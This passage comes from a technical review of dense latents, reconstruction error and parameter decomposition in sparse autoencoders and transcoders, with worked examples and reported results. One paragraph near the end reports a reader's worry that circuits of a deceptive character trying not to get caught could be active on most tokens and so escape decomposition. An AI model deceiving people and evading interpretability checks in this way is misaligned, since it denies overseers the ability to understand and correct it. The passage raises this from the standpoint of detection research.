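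Chen and Batson found no opposite pairs among their transcoder's latents. The two latents with the most complementary meanings, one for tokens unlikely to end a sentence and one for possible ends of sentences, had a cosine similarity of only −0.14. They point out that a transcoder's latents represent steps in a computation. Opposite values of a signal need not lead to opposite steps, so the lack of such pairs doesn't contradict the results for SAEs.

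### Regulating uncertainty

The nullspace latents show how a direction can matter even if it has almost no direct effect on which token the model predicts. At the end of a transformer, a normalisation step called RMSNorm divides the residual stream $\mathbf{x}$ by its root mean square. The unembedding matrix $W_U$ then turns the result into a score, or logit, for every possible next token. Leaving out some details,

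$$\text{logits} = W_U\,\frac{\mathbf{x}}{\mathrm{rms}(\mathbf{x})}.$$

The model converts the logits into probabilities. The entropy of these probabilities measures how uncertain the prediction is. It is low if one token has nearly all the probability and high if many tokens share it.

$W_U$ maps some directions almost to zero, and these form its approximate nullspace. If the model adds a component to $\mathbf{x}$ along one of them, $W_U\mathbf{x}$ barely changes. But $\mathbf{x}$ gets longer, so RMSNorm divides it by a larger number and all the logits shrink towards zero. This spreads the probability more evenly and raises the entropy.

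For example, suppose there are three possible tokens, with logits of 4, 2 and 0. Their probabilities are about 87%, 12% and 2%. If a component in the nullspace doubles the length of $\mathbf{x}$, the logits fall to 2, 1 and 0, and the probabilities become 67%, 24% and 9%. The tokens keep the same order, but the entropy rises from 0.64 to 1.20 bits. The model can therefore use one direction to control its confidence.

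*Antipodal Pairing and Mechanistic Signals in Dense SAE Latents*, another workshop paper, had already connected dense latents with this part of the unembedding matrix. Sun and colleagues found that only about 0.4% of the latents in layer 25 passed their nullspace test, but three-quarters of those were dense. To test whether these latents affect entropy, the researchers replaced each activation's component along a latent's direction with a constant. They compared the most strongly aligned latents with 50 random ones.

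Some nullspace latents changed the entropy far more than the random ones. The largest effect came from one member of an opposite pair whose combined activity also closely tracked the entropy of the model's predictions. Removing its direction lowered the entropy, as we would expect if it normally makes $\mathbf{x}$ longer. Sun and colleagues then repeated the test with RMSNorm's divisor fixed at its original value. The effect became much smaller, so most of it must pass through the normalisation.

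This is the strongest case for a real dense signal, because the experiment changed the signal and blocked the route by which it should act. Every prediction has some level of uncertainty, so the signal is relevant on every token. Yet the usual ways of interpreting a latent would miss it, because the text that activates these latents shows no clear pattern and the tokens they promote are mostly ones the model rarely saw in training. Other nullspace latents had almost no effect on entropy, and their function is unknown. Sun and colleagues speculate that some may be involved in attention sinks, the tokens that receive most of the attention.

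### Latents whose meaning depends on the text

In the middle layers, some dense latents stay active for long stretches of text. Sun and colleagues asked a language model to explain one of them from five examples. The explanations were specific when all five examples came from one text, such as mentions of the band Greta Van Fleet, but vague when they came from different texts, such as references to named entities.

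When the topic changes, one latent in a pair often stops firing and its opposite starts. A pair in layer 12 seemed to separate facts about a casino from the search for a buyer in one text, and healthcare from a press conference in another. Sun and colleagues suggest that the pair's direction works like a register in a computer, whose contents depend on the program that is running. The direction would track the current topic, and each text would determine what its two ends stand for.

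They tested this by steering, which means changing an activation to influence what the model writes:

1. They gave Gemma 2 2B at least 400 tokens of text and collected the phrases on which each latent of a pair was active.
2. The model continued the text without steering.
3. It then wrote two more continuations, one steered towards each latent. For these, Sun and colleagues removed the activation's component along the pair's directions and added the chosen latent's direction at twice the strength it had shown earlier in the text.
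4. Another language model judged whether each continuation was closer to the first latent's phrases, closer to the second's, or unclear.

The percentages here cover only cases in which steering changed the judgement, because the unsteered continuation may already favour one topic. For the layer 12 pair with indices 14906 and 14599, 76.5% of these changes went the intended way. For a pair in layer 13, 81.5% did.

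They then had the judge compare the continuations with phrases that had activated the same latents in other texts. Across the 11 pairs they list, which were among the most successful at steering, the share of "unclear" judgements rose from 2–5% to 53–80%. Steering towards a latent therefore brought up a topic from the current text, not one the latent represents in every text.

This fits the register hypothesis, but it also fits a more abstract fixed meaning. Suppose one latent always meant "the main subject" and its opposite always meant "a side topic". Steering towards the first would make the model write about the main subject of the current text, so the phrases it produced for different texts would look unrelated. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that they can't rule out a general meaning that is hard to name. In either case, a topic label based on a few texts would be wrong for most others.

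### Changes from layer to layer

In layers 0 to 4, the number of latents just above the 5% and 10% density thresholds briefly jumps, mostly because of meaningful-word latents. The share of dense latents is stable from layer 5 to layer 23, then rises in the last two layers, where the alphabet and nullspace latents appear.

Sun and colleagues also compared the subspaces spanned in different layers by the densest latents, those active on more than 20% of tokens. They measured the typical angle between each pair of subspaces, which is near 0° for overlapping subspaces and near 90° for unrelated ones. Layers 0 to 4 shared one subspace and layers 10 to 22 another, while the last few layers differed from both. Subspaces spanned by random non-dense latents were nearly perpendicular for every pair of layers. Some dense signals therefore seem to stay in the same subspace for many layers, even though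 their role shifts from position and grammar to topics and then to control of the output.

### Dense latents without an explanation

Sun and colleagues explained fewer than half of the dense latents they found. Their classes come mainly from one small model, with one dictionary size and one level of sparsity per layer. They chose the cutoffs for the classes partly for illustration, and a few latents fit more than one class. Interventions support the entropy and context-binding classes, and the model's weights connect the alphabet latents to its output. The position and meaningful-word classes rest on correlations, which do not show that the model uses the signals.

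Some of the remaining dense latents may be blends of unrelated sparse features. If a latent responds a little to each of 100 independent features, and each feature is active on 0.2% of tokens, the latent will be active on about 18% of tokens. It would count as dense even though the model has no corresponding dense signal. The retraining experiment can't rule out such blends, because removing a blend's direction could also stop it from forming again.

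Other dense latents may make sense only in combination, as Anthropic's Chen and Batson suggest for the four they could not interpret. For example, one latent might track the sum of two quantities that are always present, such as position in the sentence and position in the paragraph, while another tracks their difference. Neither latent matches either position, but together they determine both exactly. Sun and colleagues saw signs of such mixing. Latents that tracked the distance from the last full stop usually also tracked the distance from the last line break, though this could be because the two distances are correlated in ordinary text.

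## What the dictionary fails to reconstruct

Dense latents are hard to interpret, but they at least appear in the list of active latents. Signals that an SAE leaves out end up in its reconstruction error. When Gao and colleagues replaced GPT-4's activations with the reconstructions from their SAE with 16 million latents, the model predicted text only about as well as one trained with a tenth of GPT-4's compute.

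### An error that wider dictionaries don't remove

One might expect the error to fall towards zero as the dictionary grows, but a formula with a constant term fitted Gao and colleagues' results much better. For GPT-4 SAEs with $n$ latents, $k$ of them active, the fraction of variance unexplained was roughly

$$\text{Error}(n,k) = A(n,k) + 0.27\,k^{-0.085},$$

where $A$ shrinks towards zero as $n$ grows. With 32 active latents, the constant term is about 0.20. By the same formula, $A$ is about 0.10 at 16 million latents, so two-thirds of the error would remain however many more latents one added. Allowing 128 active latents lowers the constant only to about 0.18.

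The constant describes the trend over the SAE sizes that Gao and colleagues tried. It can't be a true limit, because an infinitely wide SAE could reconstruct everything. Gao and colleagues had not been sure there would be a constant, and suggested that activations may contain structure other than sparse features. The extreme case is unstructured noise, which points in a new direction on each token, so a dictionary entry that fits it on one token is of little use on the next.

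### Splitting the error in two

Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, took this suggestion as their starting point and studied the error itself. They used published SAEs for Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B, and about 247,000 activations from ordinary text. For each SAE, they found the matrix $B$ that best predicts the error from the original activation:

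$$\mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}} = B\mathbf{x} + \mathbf{r}.$$

They call $B\mathbf{x}$ the linear error and the remainder $\mathbf{r}$ the nonlinear error. They also trained a linear probe to predict the error's squared length.

The probe explained between 70% and 95% of the variance in squared length for most SAEs, though it did worse in the first and last few layers. The matrix explained between 15% and 72% of the variance in the error vector, and less for SAEs with more latents or a higher L0. The predicted error had a cosine similarity of only about 0.5 with the activation, so the matrix does more than correct for latents whose values are too small, which would give a similarity near 1.

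As the dictionary grew at a fixed L0, the linear error in the middle layers shrank, while the nonlinear error stayed at roughly the same share of the activations' variance. The same was true on individual tokens, and larger SAEs had high error on mostly the same tokens as smaller ones. In other layers, the nonlinear error fell slightly.

Engels and colleagues gave Gemma 2 9B the SAE's output plus either the linear or the nonlinear part of the error, and measured how much this improved the model's predictions. Each part helped roughly in proportion to its size, though the linear part may have helped slightly more.

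### What the linear part contains

Rare features that the SAE hasn't learned also produce linear error, so the linear error need not be the dense structure that Gao and colleagues suspected. Suppose a missing feature has direction $\mathbf{v}$, perpendicular to everything else, and takes the value 10 on one token in a thousand. The error then contains $10\mathbf{v}$ on those tokens and nothing along $\mathbf{v}$ on the others. A matrix that keeps only the part of the activation along $\mathbf{v}$ predicts this part of the error perfectly, whether the feature is active on one token in a thousand or on every token.

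Engels and colleagues therefore model the error as the sum of features absent from the dictionary, a dense component, and mistakes the SAE makes in reconstructing the features it has learned. They expect the absent features and the dense component to make up most of the linear error, and the SAE's mistakes most of the nonlinear error. A larger dictionary has fewer absent features, so the linear error left in a very large one should come from the dense component. Their fitted curve for the total error levels off above the nonlinear error, which suggests that some dense structure exists, but this depends on extending both trends beyond the largest SAEs they studied.

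They tested the reasoning on artificial data. They used an SAE's reconstructions as activations, so that they knew every feature, and added noise to both these activations and the SAE's output. Their estimate of the dense component correlated at 0.98 with the noise in the activations, and their estimate of the SAE's mistakes correlated at 0.90 with the noise in its output. When they built activations from random vectors instead, the method failed even without noise.

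Their dense component is also broader than the dense signals in earlier sections, because it includes noise and anything else that does not fit into a few directions. A single direction that is always active is a simpler case. In the earlier JumpReLU example, the linearly predictable share of the error equals the share of the signal's variance that the SAE loses. For a signal with a variance of 0.05, that share is 83%, so the error is nearly a copy of the signal. For a signal with a variance of 1, it is 3%, and the error is zero on most tokens and almost entirely nonlinear. Weak dense signals should therefore appear mainly in the linearly predictable part of the error.

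The high score of the probe for the error's length is weaker evidence against dense signals in the error than it seems. If missing features are either off or on at a fixed strength, and their directions are perpendicular, a linear probe can predict the squared length exactly. A dense signal $s$ that is positive as often as negative adds $s^2$, which no multiple of $s$ can predict. The high score therefore fits an error made of rare features, as Engels and colleagues conclude. But if a feature active on 0.1% of tokens and a dense signal with a bell-shaped distribution add the same average amount to the squared length, the rare feature adds about 500 times as much to its variance. The error could therefore contain a good deal of dense signal without lowering the score much.

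The cause of the nonlinear error is less clear. Choosing the active latents with a slower, more accurate algorithm reduced the total error by 3–5% but left the nonlinear part almost unchanged, so a poor encoder is probably not the main cause. New SAEs trained on the nonlinear error left 59% of its variance unexplained, compared with 54% for SAEs trained on the linear error, and their latents were slightly less interpretable than those of the linear-error SAEs. These modest differences fit the view that the nonlinear error contains fewer ordinary features.

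### Features that need more than one direction

Each feature so far has had a single direction, but some quantities have a more complicated shape. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) found that Llama-3.1-8B represents days of the week, colours, ages and temperatures along curves or surfaces, which they call manifolds. When they moved an activation from the centre of the "Wednesday" tokens to the centre of the "Thursday" tokens, the model's predictions changed smoothly.

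Suppose a model represents hue as a point on a circle. An SAE can reconstruct every hue with a small, fixed group of latents that spans the circle's plane, which Bhalla and colleagues call capture. It can also tile the circle, with each latent covering a different range of hues. If one latent is active at a time, seven evenly spaced latents fail to reconstruct about 6% of the circle's variance, and fourteen fail to reconstruct about 1.7%. Tiling works well for a circle, but the number of latents it needs grows very quickly with the number of dimensions.

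Bhalla and colleagues trained five SAE designs on layer 19 of Llama-3.1-8B. For each manifold, they picked the most useful latents one by one and measured how much of the manifold the group could reconstruct. Reconstruction accuracy kept rising well past the number of latents that capture would need. The SAEs had spread each manifold over many partly redundant latents, which Bhalla and colleagues call dilution. On the manifold of years, for example, most SAEs had some latents for the final digit, active every ten years, and others for the decade.

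An SAE that reconstructs well preserves a curved feature's shape even if no single latent reveals it, so the main difficulty is interpreting the dictionary. Tiling the curve with latents does leave some error, and nearly all of it is nonlinear in the circle example. Curved features may therefore explain part of the nonlinear error that Engels and colleagues found. But doubling the number of latents on the circle cuts the error to about a quarter, so curved features can't easily explain why the nonlinear error stays constant as SAEs grow, unless few of the new latents go to them.

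Bhalla and colleagues also tried to regroup related latents by modelling which ones tend to be active together and which exclude each other, after allowing for how often each is active. This recovered groups for temperature, colour and political bias, and found a new one for uncertainty in scientific measurements. They consider the method an unreliable workaround, because latents that respond to several things blur the groups. It may be especially weak for dense signals, since latents active on nearly every input have only weak links to others in this model.

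### When sparsity keeps the cue and drops the rest

A signal spread over many directions can also vanish when the dictionary is perfect. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, analyse text in which a model reasons step by step. Such text often contains a stable cue, such as the word "wait", but its phrasing and the order of its steps vary widely. They model an activation as

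$$\mathbf{h} = a\,\mathbf{v}_1 + b\,\mathbf{g}.$$

The direction $\mathbf{v}_1$ carries the cue. The vector $\mathbf{g}$ is random, with an average squared length of 1 spread evenly over $m$ other directions. These directions are perpendicular, and the dictionary contains all of them.

With an L1 penalty of strength $\lambda$, the shrinkage and the cut-off are both $\lambda/2$. The cue is one large coefficient, so most of it survives. The variation consists of many coefficients, each of typical size $b/\sqrt{m}$, and these fall below the cut-off as $m$ grows. If $a$ and $b$ are both 1 and $\lambda$ is 0.5, the cue shrinks from 1 to 0.75 whatever the number of directions, but the variation almost disappears:

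| Directions of variation | Share of its squared length that remains |
|---|---|
| 4 | 42% |
| 16 | 15% |
| 64 | 1.2% |
| 256 | less than 0.001% |

Ma and colleagues prove a similar result for TopK. For example, with 32 slots and 1,000 directions of variation, the SAE would keep the whole cue but only about 20% of the variation.

Within reasoning text, this variation is a dense signal with many dimensions, because some of it is present on every token. Nearly all the lost part would count as linear error in the split by Engels and colleagues. The result assumes that the variation is spread evenly in all directions, which leaves no sparse pattern to find. If real reasoning is made up of distinct steps, such as checking a result or trying another approach, an SAE could give each kind of step its own latent. Ma and colleagues present the model as motivation for their experiments rather than a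 full account of SAE training.

Ma and colleagues looked for latents that responded more strongly to worked reasoning than to ordinary web text, and took the top 100 from each of 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset. They then inserted a few of the words that each latent responded to most strongly into ordinary text. This significantly raised the activity of 45–90% of the latents, depending on the combination. That range includes small effects and is based on the strongest result from several ways of inserting the words. In the 14 combinations for their main models, 23–66% of the latents showed a large effect.

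Gemini 3 Pro searched for counterexamples to 248 of the latents that passed this test, with up to ten rounds of attempts per latent. It wrote text that contained no reasoning but was meant to activate the latent, and rephrased reasoning in ways meant to leave it inactive. None of the 248 met the study's definition of a genuine reasoning feature. Many responded to stock openings such as "Let's break down". The standard was strict, and a search this persistent would probably find exceptions for many latents whose meaning people accept.

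None of three latents improved Gemma 3 12B's scores on two hard benchmarks when strengthened, and one cut its accuracy on graduate-level science questions from 38% to 14%.

In these experiments, many of the latents that separate reasoning from other text do track cues, which supports half of the theory. The experiments don't test the other half, that the richer variation is lost in the reconstruction error. Ma and colleagues note that this variation could also be spread across many latents, which would make it hard to see but not missing.

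### Partly random dictionaries

All of this assumes that the latents an SAE learns match features of the model. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) questioned whether the usual metrics can establish that. They built artificial 100-dimensional activations from 3,200 known features, with about 20 active at a time. When some features were much more common than others, four SAE designs each explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the features, but the other three recovered only 7–9%, almost all of them among the most common. The missing features were mainly rare ones, which fits the view that absent sparse features make up much of the linear error.

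They then trained SAEs on Gemma 2 2B with some parts fixed at random values. One version froze the decoder directions, and another froze the encoder weights. A "soft-frozen" version let each decoder direction move but kept its cosine similarity with its random starting point at 0.8 or more. The table shows results for the BatchTopK design with an L0 of 160. Probing measures how well a single latent identifies a concept such as sentiment, where guessing scores 0.5. Editing measures whether changing latents can alter one fact about something without altering others.

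| Version | Variance explained | Probing | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

No single random version came close to trained SAEs on every measure, although Korznikov and colleagues conclude that the random versions match them. Across all their models and designs, trained SAEs explained significantly more variance in all 30 comparisons, and did significantly better in 21 of 30 on probing and 20 of 30 on editing. The soft-frozen version was nearly as interpretable, scoring 0.88 compared with 0.90 for trained SAEs.

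The soft-frozen directions are also less random than the name suggests, because training had plenty of room to change them. A direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can still have a similarity of 0.6 to any feature perpendicular to that point, while two random directions in this model typically have a similarity of only about 0.02. But raising the minimum similarity to the starting point from 0.8 to 0.95 lowered the probing score only from 0.66 to 0.64 and the editing score from 0.73 to 0.68, which suggests that these metrics depend little on the exact directions.

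A related test randomised the language model instead of the SAE. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* reports that SAEs often had similar interpretability and reconstruction scores whether the Pythia model was trained or random. In later tests on the vision model DINOv2, described in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026), SAEs with random decoders reconstructed activations worse than trained ones in every setting, even though they used more active latents. This shows that SAE training improves reconstruction, as Korznikov and colleagues also found, but it does not show that the learned latents match the model's features.

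Korznikov and colleagues describe their results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs rather than of SAEs themselves. Their experiments on artificial data also didn't test dense signals, because even the most common feature was active on only about 6% of samples.

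## Decompositions that leave room for a dense part

An SAE has to represent rare signals and signals present on every token with the same limited set of active latents. Several newer methods represent dense signals separately, with little or no penalty for being active on every token. The simplest method removes PC1 before training, which handles only a single direction. Others learn a larger dense part alongside the dictionary, or decompose the model's weights instead of its activations.

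### A linear path beside the dictionary

Deng, Jin and colleagues, in *Decompose Sparsely Where You Should, Absorb Densely Where You Should Not*, run a narrow linear path in parallel with the SAE. In outline, the reconstruction is the sum of the two outputs:

$$\hat{\mathbf{x}} = W_{\text{dec}}\mathbf{f} + \mathbf{b}_{\text{dec}} + UV^\top\mathbf{x}.$$

Here $V^\top$ computes $r$ weighted sums of the activation's coordinates, and $U$ turns them back into a vector. The sums can be positive or negative, and no sparsity limit applies to them. If the activation contains $s\mathbf{v}$, as in the earlier examples, and the path includes the direction $\mathbf{v}$, the path can return $s\mathbf{v}$ on every token without needing a pair of opposite latents, a slot or a cut-off.

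The path has to be narrow because if $r$ equalled the number of dimensions, the path could copy the activation and leave nothing for the dictionary to reconstruct. Deng and colleagues used $r = 24$ on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, whose residual stream has 2,304 dimensions. They tested two SAE designs, BatchTopK and Matryoshka. BatchTopK limits the number of active latents across a batch rather than on each token, and Matryoshka trains nested dictionaries of increasing size.

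The path cut the number of dense latents by up to 84%. At the same sparsity, both designs also did better on two other tests. One measures how well a classifier can recognise a concept from a few latents, and the other checks whether changing a concept's latents disrupts that concept but not others. Sun and colleagues had already shown that dense latents mostly disappear if one removes the subspace they span and retrains the SAE. Deng and colleagues' result is consistent with this, and their method doesn't require a list of dense latents beforehand.

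However, the path separates signals by direction rather than by how often they are active. The part it absorbed matched the top principal components and the few coordinates with unusually large values, so it mostly took the strongest signals. In the earlier JumpReLU example, a signal with a variance of 1 adds about 0.19 to the loss, mostly through the penalty on active latents, while one with a variance of 0.05 adds about 0.05. Moving the strong signal into the path lowers the loss about four times as much, so training favors it even though the SAE already represents it far better than the weak one. A narrow path can therefore remove dense latents from the dictionary but leave weak dense signals in the reconstruction error.

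### What the removal tests establish

Deng and colleagues call the absorbed part a "computational scaffold" because the model predicts text far worse without it. They measured this with cross-entropy, the average of $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gave to the actual next token. Removing the absorbed part multiplied the cross-entropy by 7.5, while removing the top 24 principal components, which span nearly the same subspace, multiplied it by only 2.8.

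Neuronpedia's *gemma-2-2b · 12-gemmascope-res-16k*, which reports test results for an ordinary SAE on the same layer, lists a cross-entropy of 2.94 for the intact model and 12.44 after ablating the layer. Assigning equal probability to all 256,000 of Gemma's tokens would give 12.45. If Deng and colleagues started from a similar value, removing the absorbed part raised the cross-entropy to about 22, which is much worse than equal guessing, so the model must have been confident in the wrong tokens.

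Losing information need not have this effect by itself, because a model without information about the text can still spread probability across many tokens. Some of the damage may come from giving later layers activations unlike any they received in training. In LLaMA2-7B, setting massive activations to zero did great damage, but setting them to their averages did none. The same substitution in Gemma would help distinguish damage caused by a missing constant from damage caused by a missing signal.

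The gap between 7.5 and 2.8 rules out the explanation that removing any 24 high-variance directions does this much harm. The actual cause is less clear. One factor may be small angles between subspaces, which matter when values are large. If a component has a length of 1,000 and two subspaces differ by one degree along it, removing one of them leaves a remnant about 17 long. The path might also overshoot in some directions while the latents cancel the excess, as the tiles for PC1 do. Removing the path from the reconstruction would then leave the latents' contribution uncancelled.

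Deng and colleagues also removed the 787 latents that best matched the absorbed part, and the cross-entropy rose only 2.9 times. They conclude that sparse dictionaries encode this part redundantly. The ordinary SAE on Neuronpedia supports this, since its full reconstruction raises the cross-entropy only from 2.94 to 3.05. An SAE that had lost most of the scaffold would be very unlikely to keep the increase that small. The dictionary seems to contain the strong dense signals, but spread over so many latents that much of the signal remains after hundreds are removed.

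The last test used a classifier that could identify the topic of questions from MMLU, a set of exam questions on many subjects, 98.7% of the time. Removing 2,048 topic-related latents hardly changed this accuracy, but removing the absorbed part reduced it to chance. This is the best evidence that the absorbed part carries meaning as well as constants, and it is consistent with the dense latents in Gemma's middle layers that seem to track the current topic. But a classifier trained on intact activations can fail just because the removal shifts all its scores. Only a new classifier trained after the removal could show that the topic is nowhere else in the activation.

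These results all come from one layer of one small model. PC1's share of the variance differs widely between models, so the right width for the path and the benefit from adding it could differ too.

### Skip transcoders

Paulo and Belrose, with Stepan Shabalin, had earlier added a linear path to transcoders, which predict the output of one part of a model from its input. Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose (2025), in *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability*, define a skip transcoder as

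$$f(\mathbf{x}) = W_2\,\text{TopK}(W_1\mathbf{x} + \mathbf{b}_1) + W_{\text{skip}}\,\mathbf{x} + \mathbf{b}_2.$$

They used it to imitate MLP layers, the parts of a transformer that process each token separately. Within any small region of inputs, an MLP behaves roughly like a linear map that uses many directions at once. A transcoder with 32 active latents can imitate only a map that uses at most 32 directions, but the matrix $W_{\text{skip}}$ has no such limit. In an SAE, this matrix would make the task trivial by copying the input to the output, but it can't do that here because the MLP's output differs from its input.

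The table shows results with 32 active latents. The loss increase is the rise in the model's cross-entropy when the sparse model's output replaces the original values. The detection score measures how well a language model can pick out the text that activates a latent, given an explanation of that latent.

| Model | Loss increase: SAE | Transcoder | Skip transcoder | Detection: SAE | Transcoder | Skip transcoder |
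|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 1.10% | 1.23% | 0.73% | 70.2% | 78.7% | 80.9% |
| Pythia-410M | 0.49% | – | 0.43% | 72.7% | – | 83.8% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 1.50% | – | 1.00% | 71.7% | – | 79.4% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 1.60% | – | 0.53% | 75.8% | – | 79.6% |

Transcoders can be compared with and without the skip path only on Pythia-160M. In that model, switching to a transcoder produced most of the gain in interpretability, and adding the skip path produced all of the improvement in loss. *Binary Sparse Coding for Interpretability* (2025) uses skip transcoders partly because the skip path makes up for ordinary transcoders' sometimes worse reconstruction.

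In four layers of Gemma 2 2B, the skip transcoders explained 67–82% of the variance in the MLP's output, compared with 17–22% for the SAEs. Some of that gain must come from the skip path, but we can't tell how much without an ordinary transcoder for comparison. Paulo and colleagues left interpreting $W_{\text{skip}}$ to future work and suggested breaking the matrix into its main input and output directions.

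The skip path also seems to have done little to reduce dense latents. The main text of *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders* reports no significant difference in density between SAEs and skip transcoders. Its appendix describes fewer high-density latents in transcoders than in SAEs, but similar densities in transcoders with and without the skip path.

A dense signal can need latents even when a linear path is available. Suppose an MLP reads a signal $s$ that follows a bell curve centred on zero, and writes $|s|$. No multiple of $s$ helps predict $|s|$, so the latents have to predict it on every token without help from the linear path. Anthropic's Chen and Batson found interpretable dense latents in a transcoder, which would make sense if those latents represent nonlinear steps of this kind.

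*ReSAE* (2026) puts the linear path between layers. For each pair of selected layers, it fits a matrix $A$ and a vector $\mathbf{c}$ that best predict the later activation from the earlier one, and then trains an SAE only on what the prediction misses:

$$\mathbf{r} = \mathbf{h}_{\text{later}} - (A\,\mathbf{h}_{\text{earlier}} + \mathbf{c}).$$

Each SAE is meant to encode only what is new at its layer. Many dense signals in Gemma 2 2B stay in the same subspace for a dozen layers, so the prediction should remove them, along with any rare feature that the model carries forward unchanged. At the earliest selected layer, *ReSAE* subtracts only the average activation, so the dense signals remain in that SAE's input.

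### Decomposing weights instead of activations

Activations are the results of a model's computation, and the weights determine how the model produces them. Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, therefore decompose the weights. Their method, attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD), treats all the weights as one long vector $\theta^*$ and looks for components $P_c$ that add up to it. It trains them with three losses:

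1. **Faithfulness** is the squared difference between $\theta^*$ and $\sum_c P_c$.
2. **Minimality** concerns individual inputs. APD estimates how much each component affects the output, keeps only the most influential ones, and runs the network with their sum as its weights. The loss measures how far the output moves from the original.
3. **Simplicity** penalises active components whose weight matrices use many independent directions.

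One test of APD used the network from *Toy Models of Superposition* that compresses five features into two dimensions. Its weight matrix has two rows and five columns, and each column holds one feature's direction. If only the third feature is active, only the third column affects the result. The natural components are therefore five matrices, each with one of the original columns and zeros everywhere else.

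APD learned columns that pointed in almost the same directions as the originals, with an average cosine similarity of 0.998, though they were about 11% too short. Singular value decomposition, a standard way to split up a matrix, could not have found all the original columns, because it gives at most two components for a matrix with two rows. But APD needed a special adjustment to work on this network, was sensitive to its settings, and took too much compute to run on anything beyond toy models.

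Every feature in that example is rare, but the network adds its biases on every input. Braun and colleagues treated the biases as a single component that is always active, rather than decomposing them.

They also considered a layer that applies the same $d$-dimensional linear map to every input. A transcoder could represent this map with more and more latents, each active on fewer inputs. APD can't keep adding components in this way because they must add up to the original weights. Its losses would be lowest with one $d$-dimensional component. If $d$ is 100, that component counts as one active component, whereas 100 one-dimensional pieces would count as 100 on every input.

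APD therefore represents a computation used on every input more compactly than an SAE does. It also doesn't need opposite pairs, because one component can act on both positive and negative values. But the same pressure toward compactness discourages splitting up the dense part. If a layer always performs two unrelated linear steps, APD's objective favors merging them into one component.

### Subcomponents that are nearly always in use

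*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) introduced a version that needs less compute, is less sensitive to its settings, and avoids the shrinkage. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) introduced adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD) and applied it to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters.

VPD decomposes each weight matrix into a sum of subcomponents, $W \approx \sum_c \mathbf{u}_c\mathbf{v}_c^\top$. Each subcomponent reads the activation along one direction, $\mathbf{v}_c$, and writes along another, $\mathbf{u}_c$. A separate network estimates how necessary each subcomponent is on each token, from 0 to 1. If the estimate is $g$, multiplying the subcomponent by any number between $g$ and 1 should leave the model's output unchanged. During training, an adversary searches for the combination of multipliers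 that changes the output most, and the loss penalises that change.

The adversary makes it hard to represent a dense computation as several rare ones. Suppose VPD replaced a subcomponent needed on every token with ten near-copies, each for a different kind of text, and marked only one at a time as necessary. The adversary could leave the other nine switched on, making their combined output up to ten times too large. When Bushnaq and colleagues increased the number of available subcomponents eightfold, the number in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000. The number of transcoder latents in use, by contrast, grew roughly in proportion to dictionary size.

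VPD mildly penalizes frequent use. For a subcomponent that is fully necessary on $n$ tokens in a batch, the penalty per use is proportional to $\log_2(1 + n)$. In a batch of 100,000 tokens, this logarithm is 16.6 for a subcomponent that is fully necessary on every token and 6.7 for one that is fully necessary on 0.1% of tokens, so the penalty per use is about 2.5 times as large for the dense one.

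The main decomposition used 9,972 subcomponents, an average of 205 of which were necessary on each token. Two in the second layer were necessary on 96.7% and 99.8% of tokens. One belongs to the matrix that produces queries and the other to the matrix that produces keys. Attention depends on how well a query computed at one token matches a key computed at another. Bushnaq and colleagues calculated from the weights how strongly the two subcomponents interact at different distances between tokens. The interaction was strongest for nearby tokens and weak or negative for distant ones, so the pair seems to direct attention to the previous token and other recent ones. It does this across several attention heads, the units into which a transformer divides each attention layer.

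This is a dense computation with a clear function, and the researchers could identify it without looking for a pattern in the text that activates it. It is also an easy case, because the two subcomponents belong to different matrices. If one matrix contains two that every token needs, VPD has no reason to prefer them to a different pair:

$$\mathbf{u}_1\mathbf{v}_1^\top + \mathbf{u}_2\mathbf{v}_2^\top = \tfrac{1}{2}(\mathbf{u}_1+\mathbf{u}_2)(\mathbf{v}_1+\mathbf{v}_2)^\top + \tfrac{1}{2}(\mathbf{u}_1-\mathbf{u}_2)(\mathbf{v}_1-\mathbf{v}_2)^\top.$$

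Both pairs have the same sum and the same number of subcomponents. If every token needs both members of either pair, the adversary can't switch any of them off, and the frequency penalty is the same for both pairs. Dense latents in SAEs have a similar ambiguity.

In an online discussion of *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, a reader raised the related worry that circuits that matter for safety, such as those of a deceptive character trying not to get caught, might be active on many tokens once they drive a model's behaviour. One of the developers replied that VPD can find circuits used almost everywhere, but would have trouble separating many of them in the same layer if all were used on every token. The developer said VPD should in theory be able to separate two circuits that are used often but not on every token, though they did not know whether this would work in practice.

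VPD also leaves part of the model's behaviour unexplained. The original model has a cross-entropy of 2.71, and the full set of subcomponents gives 2.72. Using only the subcomponents that VPD marks as necessary on each token raises it to 2.94, about the level the model had reached after 12% of its training. An adversary can also use the supposedly unnecessary subcomponents to change the model's predictions, and the divergence from the original predictions grew from 0.83 after 20 steps of search to 25 after 160. Some subcomponents also seemed to do two unrelated jobs, one when the value they read was strongly positive and another when it was strongly negative. SAEs tend to do the opposite and split one signed quantity into two latents.

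### What moves out of view

Separating the dense part of a representation from the sparse part can raise the average interpretability score of the sparse latents without improving anyone's understanding of the dense part. Suppose 32 latents are active on a token, of which 24 have an interpretability score of 0.9 and eight dense ones have a score of 0.6. The average is 0.825. If a linear path takes over the eight dense signals and rare latents with a score of 0.9 replace them, the average rises to 0.9.

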